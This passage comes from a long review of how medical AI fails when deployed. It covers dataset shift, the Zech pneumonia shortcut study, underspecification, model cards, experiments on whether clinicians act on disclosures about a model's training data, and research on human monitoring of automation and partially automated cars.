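Facts about equipment also help a hospital interpret its monitoring data. Suppose the share of women the screening software flags rises from 5% to 8% in a month. More of the women screened may have cancer, or the images may look different. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes that both changes can affect a model's scores in similar ways, and that correcting the scores for disease frequency works only if nothing else has changed. If the hospital installed a new scanner that month, it has good reason to suspect the scanner.

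The remedy depends on the cause. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports resetting the threshold, but a reset can't help if the new images have led the software to give healthy women higher scores than women with cancer.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

All four facts concern differences between training and use. A model can also go wrong because of a pattern inside the training data. In shortcut learning, it gets the right answers by using something that merely accompanies the disease in those data. For example, doctors often mark the skin around a suspicious mole with surgical ink, and Winkler and colleagues found in 2019 that a skin cancer model relied heavily on the ink.

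The best-known medical case comes from Zech and colleagues, who also trained a model on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays together. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen ill patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. The model scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

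The model did much worse on each hospital separately than on the two together, scoring only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. When the X-rays are mixed, most of the ill patients come from Mount Sinai and most of the healthy ones from the NIH, so a model can rank them quite well just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital was right about more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two hospitals. It used a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, but most parts of the image were enough by themselves to identify the hospital.

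To test whether differences in disease frequency were the cause, the researchers built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was the same in every set, but its split between the hospitals varied. With 5% at each hospital, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from the same hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because the data there included only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the experiment is still good evidence that the model exploited the difference between hospitals.

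A description of the data could have exposed the shortcut if it gave the disease frequency for each hospital. It would have shown 34.2% next to 1.2%, a difference that should worry anyone who knows about shortcuts. A single figure for the pooled data, about 10%, would not have looked odd.

Even a careful description would have left out a similar problem within Mount Sinai. A network could tell portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one department stored its images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed these features only when they looked through the images by hand, so they could not have described them beforehand.

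A description of the training data also shows only that a shortcut exists, not whether the model uses it. The test in Indiana revealed the drop in performance directly, and would have revealed it even to someone who knew nothing about the training data.

But a test at another hospital will miss a shortcut that also works there. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to detect the tube instead. It would do well in tests at any hospital with the usual treatment, but fail in an emergency department, where patients have not yet had a tube inserted. As with the asthma patients whom Caruana and colleagues studied, more tests of the same sort would not reveal the danger. A description of the training data would reveal it if it gave the share of positive cases in which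 treatment had already begun.

Models for detecting COVID-19 had many of the same problems. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most published models used comparison images from a database of children aged one to five. A model could therefore do well by telling adults from children, and one line about the patients' ages would have revealed this. Other shortcuts were harder to find. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that models still learned to recognise where the images came from after the age difference and several other known cues were removed. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals, and using a training set from a single region made little difference. The article recommends that researchers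 routinely report details of patients, hospitals and image processing, so that experts can predict shortcuts. That seems right, although experts may not think of every shortcut.

### The same training can produce different models

Even an operator who knew everything about a model's training data and procedure could not work out how the model would behave in new conditions, because the same data and procedure can produce many different models.

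*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out test cases from the same source as the training data. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in a similar way, because it has many solutions and nothing in it favours one over another. When training is underspecified, which model the makers get depends on arbitrary details, such as the random starting values of the weights.

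The researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. All ten had the same design, data and procedure, and differed only in the random values at the start of the last stage of training. They performed similarly on the standard test, but their scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. This second test used only 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the smaller sample did not easily account for the extra variation (p = 0.007). Two of the models were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four camera types in the training data, but their calibration clearly differed on the fifth.

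They found something similar in a model that uses patients' records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They trained 15 versions, with five random starts for each of three designs, and all did about equally well on the standard test. They then altered the test records by shifting the time of day and removing blood tests that doctors don't need for the diagnosis. All the versions did worse on the altered records, but by different amounts. In two versions that differed only in their random start, the alterations mostly reversed different decisions. The evidence from a third set of models, for skin conditions, was weaker. Accuracy on one skin type varied between models more than chance would readily explain, but the researchers call this result exploratory.

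A description of the training would be the same for all ten eye models, so nobody could use it to pick the one that works best with the fifth camera. Somebody who also had the random starting values could rebuild a particular model exactly, but would then have to test it to see what it does.

This is a serious objection to the view that knowing how a model was trained is enough to justify relying on it, but the knowledge is still useful. The ten models behaved much alike on the four familiar cameras, so a clinic that uses one of those has some reason to expect the published test results to apply. A clinic with the fifth camera has learned that it needs its own test. Either way, the results have to come from the version that the clinic will use, because D'Amour and colleagues warn that they apply to an individual model and not to every model produced by the same procedure.

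### Model cards, datasheets and labels for clinicians

If facts about training are useful mainly as warnings and as a guide to testing, operators need them in a form they can find and read. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the most widely used form, the model card. A model card gives the model's version, intended uses, unsuitable uses and measured performance in one or two pages. It should report performance separately for different groups and combinations of groups, such as older women with dark skin.

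Model cards require less detail about training. According to the template, details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", since companies may regard them as confidential. A card should at least give the distribution of relevant factors, such as age or skin type. Fuller information belongs in a datasheet, a companion document about the dataset, which should include who labelled the data and how often the labellers agreed. Imanov and colleagues complain that the general templates for both documents neglect medical matters, such as how clinicians settled disagreements over labels and why some entries are missing from patients' records.

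In 2020 Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians, similar to the label on a medicine. It summarises what the model does, how well it performed and in which patients, and includes directions for use and warnings. The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) teaches physicians to read such documents, which it calls "nutrition labels", and to ask where the data came from, what the reference standard was, how many different patients there were, what share of cases were abnormal, and whether the makers have tested the tool on recent data. These questions cover most of what the four facts can reveal. The guide also warns physicians about tools whose makers call them "validated" without explaining how.

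All of these documents depend on what their makers choose to write. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) note in *Interactive Model Cards* that developers often leave out which uses a model is unsuited to and how it performs for different groups, partly because a good card takes a lot of work. One expert they interviewed said that model cards "look a lot more like a summary of an academic paper". A busy radiologist may get little from such a card, and even if she understood it, she might not act on it.

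### What makers disclose

The American Medical Association recommends the label approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a good source of technical details about a device. The FDA's public summaries, at least, often lack these details. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries for 691 devices that the agency had cleared by July 2023 and found that 95.5% omitted the patients' demographic characteristics, 81.6% omitted the number of sites, and 55.9% omitted whether the makers had collected the data before or during the study.

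The summaries also gave few performance figures. Only 24.0% reported sensitivity, 22.0% reported specificity, and 6.2% reported the share of positive results that were correct. A hospital could estimate that share from sensitivity, specificity and how common the disease is among its own patients, but for most devices the summary didn't give both of the first two figures.

Summaries for devices cleared from 2021 onwards more often compare performance between demographic groups (19.3%, up from 2.5%) but less often include safety assessment results (13.4%, down from 36.8%). The audit is also out of date. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, published in August 2026, counts almost twice as many devices as Lin and colleagues studied. It lists 1,059 radiology devices, of which only three have a registered trial.

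Similar gaps exist outside the United States. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined 20 studies of how radiology software approved in Japan performed on its own. None fully reported the patients' age, sex, and ethnicity or nationality, and 16 gave only the number of cases.

These audits mostly concern the evidence from testing. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* looked more closely at training, using the public documentation of 14 medical imaging products. All 14 stated the software's inputs and outputs. Five disclosed where the training data came from, and five disclosed how many examples of each diagnosis it contained. Three explained how people had labelled the data, three gave the period of collection, and two named the equipment. Vara's breast screening software scored highest for transparency, with 60.9% of the available points. A hospital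 can ask a maker for unpublished details, and a large hospital may get them. A small clinic has less bargaining power and is less able to run its own tests.

Outside medicine, developers write about training more often than about results. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as they stood in October 2022. About 74% had a section on training, 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Only a third of the training sections described the data. More of them listed settings such as the number of examples processed at a time. These settings help another developer repeat the training but don't show an operator which cases the model will get wrong.

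## Do clinicians change their decisions when told how a model was trained?

A description of a model's training data can protect patients only if someone acts on it. Many clinicians say they want such descriptions, but in experiments, reading them has changed physicians' confidence more than their decisions.

### What clinicians ask for

*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. Most of them thought that clinicians should be able to compare their patient with the patients in the training data. One clinician asked whether a model trained only on patients with stage N1 cancer would suit someone at N2, where the cancer has spread further in the lymph nodes. Others wanted to know how many patients were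 in the training data and whom the developers had left out. They found the AUC less useful, because it does not show how a model balances missed cases against false alarms at the threshold they would use.

Radiologists gave similar answers, but more of them mentioned accuracy and time than training data. For *From resistance to reliance* (2026), Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich. Nine wanted to know which patients were in the training data, three asked about the quality of the data and three about the number of cases. Seventeen named accuracy or reliability, and all 18 named the time the software would save or add. Most did not want full technical details. They compared the knowledge they needed to what they know about how an MRI scanner works, which is enough to recognise when something has gone wrong.

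An earlier study, *Hello AI* (2019) by Carrie Cai and colleagues, followed 21 pathologists as they tried out an AI assistant for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know its strengths and limits, its medical point of view, and what its makers had designed it to do best. They compared this to what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion.

Training data is not a high priority for every group of clinicians. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 Thai radiologists who use AI on chest X-rays every day. They mostly asked for heatmaps, confidence levels and a list of the findings that the software handles badly. The proposal to give them details of the training data came mainly from the AI experts in the study. In *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial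 Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025) asked about tools that infer a patient's mental state from phones and wearable sensors. Of 20 clinicians, five mentioned representative and well-documented training as a reason for trust, and eight mentioned agreement with other sources they trusted. Six mentioned agreement with their own beliefs and experience, but a tool trusted for that reason will give a clinician little help when she is wrong.

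Being asked about information probably made all of these people think of more uses for it than they would on a busy day.

### An experiment with 32 physicians

Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, measured what physicians do with facts about a model's training. Between January and April 2023, 32 physicians each chose between two unnamed treatments, "red" and "blue", for 12 versions of a 62-year-old man with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The versions differed in how active he was, whether he had kidney or lung disease, and whether his cancer had high-risk genetic features. All the data were simulated.

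The physicians received the information in stages, and after each one they chose a treatment and rated their confidence from 1 to 10:

1. They saw the results of a clinical trial, in which red held off the disease for longer than blue and had similar side effects. A banner showed whether this patient would have qualified for the trial.
2. They saw a model's prediction for this particular patient.
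3. They read whether patients like him were well represented in the model's training data, and how well the model had performed on patients from several other institutions.
4. In three scenarios, they also read whether the model had reproduced the trial's result when the researchers applied it to similar patients outside the trial.

The model's predictions changed most physicians' decisions, even though the physicians knew nothing yet about how it had been built or tested. In scenario C, where the patient qualified for the trial, all 32 physicians initially chose red. After the model predicted that red would not improve his survival, 21 switched to blue. In scenario D, the model also predicted worse side effects with red, and 28 switched.

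In four scenarios, the patient had kidney disease and would not have qualified for the trial. In the third stage, the physicians learned that the model's training data included no patients like him.

| Scenario | The model's prediction | Chose red after the trial results | Chose red after the prediction | Chose red after the training facts | Mean confidence before and after the training facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
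| I | Red extends survival; side effects similar | 27 | 29 | 24 | 6.6 → 5.9 |
| J | Red extends survival; blue has worse side effects | 21 | 28 | 22 | 7.3 → 5.5 |
| K | Red does not extend survival; side effects similar | 25 | 2 | 3 | 6.4 → 5.5 |
| L | Red does not extend survival; blue has worse side effects | 21 | 27 | 18 | 6.8 → 5.5 |

In scenario K, the prediction led 23 of the 32 physicians to switch to blue. When they learned that the training data contained no similar patients, they became less confident, but only three changed their choice again, and not all in the same direction. In scenario J, by contrast, seven physicians switched to red because of the prediction, and six switched from red to blue after reading about the training data.

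Across these four scenarios, physicians changed treatment in 25 of 128 decisions (20%) after the third stage. In the eight scenarios where the training data did include similar patients, they did so in 15 of 256 (6%). So the disclosure had some effect on decisions. But with only 32 physicians, none of the treatment changes at this stage was statistically significant after Hussain and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The drops in confidence in scenarios J and L remained significant after this correction.

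### Why so few physicians changed their minds in scenario K

One reason may be that the text describing the gap in the training data, shown in the third stage, also reported that the model scored above 0.9 on patients from other institutions. A score of 0.5 would be no better than guessing. A physician interviewed afterwards reasoned that the model "still performed well" despite the unrepresentative data. Another treated the disclosure of the gap as a disclaimer and had more confidence in the model because it was "being honest". Relying on the high scores would be reasonable if the test had included patients with kidney disease, but the text did not specify whether it had.

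Physicians who rejected the prediction also had no firm grounds for choosing red, because the trial had excluded patients like this man. They could not postpone the decision or ask a colleague. Hussain and colleagues attribute the physicians' reliance on the model to automation bias, but the patients were simulated and had no outcomes, so nobody can show that the model was wrong. The experiment does show that many physicians will rely on a prediction before they have any evidence that the model is reliable.

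Another explanation, suggested by the table, is that physicians may have leaned towards blue whenever they thought the evidence did not fit the patient. In scenarios I, J and L, the physicians who changed their minds after the third stage mostly moved from red to blue. Physicians also chose blue more often from the start for patients who did not qualify for the trial. In scenario K, nearly all of them had already chosen blue, so a physician who took the warning seriously might still have had no reason to switch.

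The interviews count against this last explanation. Six physicians worked through scenario K again while thinking aloud. Five switched from red to blue when they saw the prediction, and four of those five went back to red when they learned about the training data. Hussain and colleagues suspect that being observed affected the physicians' choices. Having to give reasons may also have made them take the warning more seriously, in which case the problem in the main experiment was partly a lack of attention. This evidence is weak, though, because only six physicians took part, all of them volunteers who had seen the scenario before.

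Physicians can also react to information without understanding it. After the study, 20 of the 32 could not correctly describe the check in the fourth stage. Yet in scenario E, being told that the model had failed this check reduced their mean confidence from 7.2 to 5.8, although the number choosing red fell only from 27 to 26. The survey did not ask them to explain the facts about training, so they may have understood those better.

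The results may not apply to other clinicians. Only 11% of the 284 physicians invited took part. All the participants were under 40, half were trainees in general internal medicine, and only three were fully trained specialists. They took part in early 2023, and many doctors have gained much more experience with AI since then. The screen also labelled the trial results "Population Level" and the predictions "Patient Level", which may have made the model seem more relevant.

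### Other experiments on disclosure

*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found even less effect. It surveyed 420 US family and internal medicine physicians between May 2023 and January 2024 about a fictional tool, MedAssist, that advised on prescribing an antidepressant or referring a patient for an assessment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Some physicians read five sentences about how to use the tool and which records it drew on. Others read these and five more about where its makers had developed and trained it, what data they had used, and its AUC. The extra sentences made no significant difference to the physicians' confidence, to whether they thought the tool improved care, or to their decisions.

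Kim and colleagues varied how much the physicians read. Hussain and colleagues also varied whether the facts were good or bad news for the patient. A general description of the training data gives a physician no particular reason to change her mind about one patient, so the null result doesn't show that she would ignore a clear mismatch between the data and her patient.

People without medical training seem to be more easily reassured. In an earlier study by the same team, patients who read a slightly more detailed description of an AI tool felt more comfortable with its use in their care. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes a more worrying case, in which 83 participants recruited online saw predictions from a biased model with different amounts of explanation. The fullest version added charts and short profiles of similar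 people from the training data. The experiment tested whether such additions could persuade people that the model was fair and useful, and judging by the title, they did. The profiles and charts were added together, so the separate effect of the profiles is unclear. Still, the study makes Ferrario and Loi's example of a physician who stopped checking his tool after seeing summary statistics more plausible.

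Disclosing accuracy has had clearer benefits. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to detect lies and could switch to an AI adviser's guess when it differed from their own. When they didn't know the adviser's accuracy, they relied equally on good, middling and poor advisers. When they knew it, they relied less on the middling and poor ones but just as much on the good one. People can use an accuracy figure directly to decide whether to take advice, but to use a fact about training they must first work out which errors it makes likely.

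Developers can do that work for clinicians in advance. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, prepared slides for 20 pathologists who were about to grade prostate biopsies with an AI assistant. The slides covered the training data, the qualifications of the people who had labelled them, and the assistant's weak points. They also included a rule for pathologists who hesitated between the two lowest grades of cancer. If the assistant chose the lower grade, they should consider its answer carefully, because tests had shown that pathologists often grade such cases too high.

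Many participants called this rule the most useful part of the slides. Some also valued knowing that the developers had tested the assistant against specialists' judgement, and one participant might have been readier to ignore the assistant without knowing this. But only nine of the 17 who answered a survey at the end mentioned the rule, although all had received a weekly summary. With the assistant's help, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly, while the other eight graded 72% correctly. Without it, the two groups did about equally well (71% and 69%). Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the fact, and the pathologists who remembered the rule may simply have been more attentive.

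### When and how to tell clinicians

Physicians in the myeloma experiment followed the model before they knew anything about its quality, so it seems sensible to give them that information first. Hussain and colleagues suggest software that makes clinicians review a model's quality before they see its prediction. Their experiment cannot show whether this would work, because every physician saw the prediction first.

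They also recommend warnings for patients who lie outside the training population. With such a warning, the clinician does not have to remember a document she read months ago and compare it with each patient. But the third stage of scenario K was in effect a warning of this kind, and it changed few decisions. A more useful warning would appear before the prediction and state the consequence, for example that nobody has tested the model on patients with kidney disease. An impressive average score should not appear next to the warning unless the score covers such patients.

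Frequent warnings soon lose their effect. Kim and colleagues cite a review in which physicians overrode around 90% of drug-interaction alerts. Mingels and colleagues interviewed Dutch clinicians, who disagreed about pop-ups for this reason and expected their colleagues to skip or forget disclaimers. Some of the AI experts preferred that the software block predictions for patients outside its scope. A blocked prediction is hard to overlook, but some clinicians wanted to judge for themselves whether a patient was in scope. One pointed out that some patients in their sixties function like people over 80, while some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests, so a fixed age limit would exclude the wrong people. Software could withhold the prediction until the clinician gives a reason for wanting it, which would leave the decision to her and might prompt the kind of reasoning that the interviews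 did.

When it is clear which patients a model's training data left out, a hospital can act on that before any clinician sees a prediction. If the makers of a breast screening tool left out women who had already had breast surgery, the hospital can send those women's mammograms to radiologists without a score. The hospital then needs to understand the training data only when it sets up the software and after each update. Hussain and colleagues also doubt that individual clinicians should have to appraise every model they use, and want regulators to screen models first.

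## How well do people monitor machines that rarely fail?

If facts about a model's training seldom change what clinicians do, patients depend more on somebody noticing when the software is wrong. Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring since the 1940s, mostly in radar operators, pilots, control-room staff and drivers. People do it poorly under some fairly common conditions, though researchers disagree about how much of this is a failing and how much is a sensible use of limited time.

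### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), describes industrial plants in which a computer handles normal running and a person takes over when something goes wrong. The designers may regard people as unreliable and automate as much of the work as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, including handling failures they did not foresee.

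The operator gets little practice at taking over. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots the target and swings back and forth around it. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching a computer may perform like a beginner when he takes over. He also starts without a clear picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture, but an emergency leaves no time for it. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first automated plants depended on supervisors who had once run them manually, and that later generations would not have the same skills.

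Watching for rare failures is also hard. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, people watched a pointer step around a blank dial and reported when it occasionally took a double step. They missed more of these as the session went on. Bainbridge concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can detect failures instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working.

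Her most sweeping claim is that the operator's task may be impossible. She argues that if a plant uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator cannot tell whether a decision is right, only whether it looks acceptable. This goes too far, because someone who makes worse decisions than a machine can still catch some of its mistakes if he has information it lacks. A patient who feels shaky and sweaty while his insulin pump shows a normal glucose reading has good reason to doubt the sensor, even if he could not have calculated the dose himself.

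### Supervising automation in a flight simulator

Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured how often people miss a machine's failures. In two experiments, 40 people each completed four 30-minute sessions on a PC-based flight simulator. In the main version, they used a joystick to keep a target centred, switched pumps to keep the fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised an automated system that monitored a set of gauges, all at the same time.

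*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure for 24 people, who were probably among the 40. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one of four gauges drifted from its normal position. If the automation detected the drift, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. If it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to spot the drift and press a key.

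For half of the participants, the automation's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block for some of them, and nine for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. Participants with alternating reliability caught about 82% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, while those with constant reliability caught about 33%. The two groups performed similarly at first, but within about 20 minutes there was a large gap between them.

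The level of reliability seemed to make no difference as long as it was constant. People whose automation missed seven malfunctions in every block did no better than people whose automation missed two. The researchers had predicted that constancy would matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, which holds that people form an opinion of a device when they first encounter it and keep that opinion as long as the device behaves the same way.

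A more reliable machine can therefore give worse results overall. The more reliable of the two constant systems caught 14 of 16 malfunctions, and if its supervisors caught a third of the other two, the combined total was about 14.7. The alternating system caught 11.5 on average, but its supervisors caught most of the rest, for a combined total of about 15.2.

For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off to simulate a complete breakdown. The people used to constant reliability caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the others.

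These conditions differ from most real supervision. The researchers had told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, so some of the neglect of the gauges came from following instructions. Even the better automation missed one malfunction in eight, a rate too high for an airliner. Robert Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions in 1996 by having the automation fail only once. People were more likely to miss this failure when it came late in a session.

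### Divided attention and declining vigilance

People may have missed the malfunctions because they shifted their attention to their other tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues tested this by having people do nothing but supervise the gauges. These people caught malfunctions very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. People were able to monitor the gauges but neglected them when they had other tasks to do.

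The other explanation is that vigilance declines with time. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, which *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) defines as becoming less likely to spot rare but relevant events the longer one watches for them. It would explain why people tended to miss the single failure when it came late. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary on this research, argues that nobody can sustain attention without lapses.

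Each explanation probably holds in some situations. The people who only had to watch gauges still had several malfunctions to deal with every ten minutes, which may have kept them alert. Their good results therefore do not refute Bainbridge's half-hour limit, which concerns displays where almost nothing happens. A radiologist reading low-scoring mammograms faces both problems, because very few of the images show cancer and she has other work waiting.

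In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that automation complacency and automation bias both occur because the operator pays too little attention to information that would show the machine is wrong. Suppose a cockpit warning system falsely reports an engine fire, and the pilot shuts down a healthy engine. He may not have looked at the temperature gauge, or he may have looked without noticing that the reading was normal. Since the warning system is usually right, ignoring the gauge usually does no harm, and this encourages him to ignore it again.

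Both problems are hard to measure because people can look at something without taking it in. An eye tracker can record that the pilot looked at the gauge, but not what he made of the reading.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Some kinds of training do help with complacency, however. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported in 2008 that people who had seen a decision aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only been warned that it could fail, though they still did not check everything they should have. People seem to learn to check by seeing failures, which are rare in a reliable machine. Bainbridge had suggested that, for this reason, the most successful automated systems may need the greatest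 investment in training.

These experiments provide less evidence about lost skill. In another part of their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time and then handed it back. They found no lasting drop in performance, but ten minutes is far too short to test Bainbridge's worry that skills fade over months or years. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) uses a lumberjack analogy, in which taller trees fall harder, to describe the overall pattern: as automation increases, routine performance improves, but people become much worse at noticing and responding to failures.

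### Can it be right to check rarely?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised the main objection to this research in 2000. Operators usually have other tasks, and checking a machine that hardly ever fails takes time away from those tasks. Even an operator who checks exactly as often as he should will miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, they write that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor design may be at fault.

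A small example shows how this works. Suppose that an operator does other work and looks at a machine every T minutes. Each look costs $1 in lost work, and a failure costs $12 for every minute until he notices it. Failures come at random, at an average rate of λ per minute, and each lasts T/2 minutes on average before he looks. His expected cost per minute is then

1/T + 12λ × T/2.

If he looks often, the first term is large. If he looks rarely, the second is. The total is lowest when T = √(1/(6λ)), which gives these results for two machines:

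| How often the machine fails | Best interval between looks | Average time before he notices a failure | Failures he notices within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 100% |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 100 minutes | 50 minutes | 10% |

The second operator is looking as often as he should. His costs come to $1.20 an hour, and they would rise to $6.06 if he looked every ten minutes. A psychologist who counted only the failures that the operator noticed within ten minutes would wrongly call him complacent. He would be complacent if he looked only once in 500 minutes, which would cost $3.12 an hour. The best interval also depends on how much harm a failure does. If a failure cost $1,200 a minute, he should look at the more reliable machine every ten minutes too.

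To show that people are complacent, then, researchers need to know how much each look takes away from other tasks and how much harm each missed failure does. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this for a flight simulation by comparing how people divided their attention in an earlier experiment with the best way to divide it. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This differs from the example above, perhaps because faults in such simulations disappear after a few seconds, so people have to look at least that often to catch them, whether there are two faults or seven. People with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than people in the other conditions, which supports the claim that they monitored poorly. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing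 complacency should have made them less efficient.

The single-failure experiment is also weaker evidence than it appears, because someone who has watched a machine work perfectly for 20 minutes has some evidence that it is reliable and could reasonably look at it less.

The objection applies less well to other findings. In the 1993 study, the automation missed the same number of malfunctions on average whether its reliability was constant or alternating, so the two groups had about equally good reason to check. People with the changing system had more to learn from each look and should perhaps have checked somewhat more, but this hardly seems enough to explain the difference between 33% and 82%. People also caught no larger share of malfunctions when their automation missed seven malfunctions in ten minutes than when it missed two, which is hard to explain if they were carefully weighing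 whether checking was worth the time. The objection also does not excuse an operator who looks at a gauge without taking in the reading, since he spends the time and gains nothing.

### Partly automated cars

Much of the recent evidence comes from cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has studied people driving such cars over a month. Its *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to seem disengaged at the end of the month as at the start. By then they were also over 12 times as likely to let go of the wheel completely as when they drove manually.

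A later trial of the same system gave similar results. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using Pilot Assist than while driving unassisted, and some did so more as they grew comfortable with it. But *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports that distraction in one of the three groups increased immediately, before those drivers had weeks of good experience with the system.

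Drivers in such trials decide when to switch the automation on, and some may do it because they already want to use their phones. In *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025), the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US charity, announced a larger study that will look into this, using data from more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months.

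In an earlier study, AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation*, drivers at first had a higher mental workload with the automation on, which the researchers took as a sign that they might be paying closer attention to their surroundings. After six to eight weeks of practice, their attention fell, at least on undemanding roads. A short test of new users could therefore overstate how well they will supervise the automation later.

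Two fatal crashes in early 2024 show the possible consequences of such inattention. Both involved Ford cars using BlueCruise, which lets the driver take both hands off the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) reports that each Ford hit a stationary car at more than 70 miles per hour, and neither the driver nor the system braked or steered. In both cases, another driver just ahead had swerved around the stationary car moments earlier.

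The San Antonio driver was looking at the car's infotainment screen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by substance use, was driving 72 miles per hour in a 45 zone, and had probably been using a phone. NTSB (2026) concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said such technologies "do lead to complacency" (Shepardson, Reuters). Two crashes cannot show how common the problem is, and in Philadelphia it is hard to separate the effect of overreliance from that of impairment and speeding.

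The crashes also bear on the argument that it can be rational to check only rarely. A car at that speed covers about 100 metres in three seconds, so a driver who wants to avoid a stopped vehicle cannot safely look away for long. Yet most journeys include no stopped vehicle, and a driver who thinks only of his own convenience and safety may find the risk worth taking. Both Ford drivers had minor injuries, while the three people who died were in other cars. The best rate of checking has to account for everyone a failure could harm, which may not include the person checking.

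### Proving that someone is paying attention

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them and issuing warnings. In an IIHS study of Tesla's Autopilot, 14 people drove more than 19,300 kilometres with the system on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every five kilometres. The Malay Mail (2024) reports that the drivers responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel. A driver can nudge the wheel in response to a warning without looking at the road. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that people will nudge the wheel every few seconds if they learn that this counts as paying attention.

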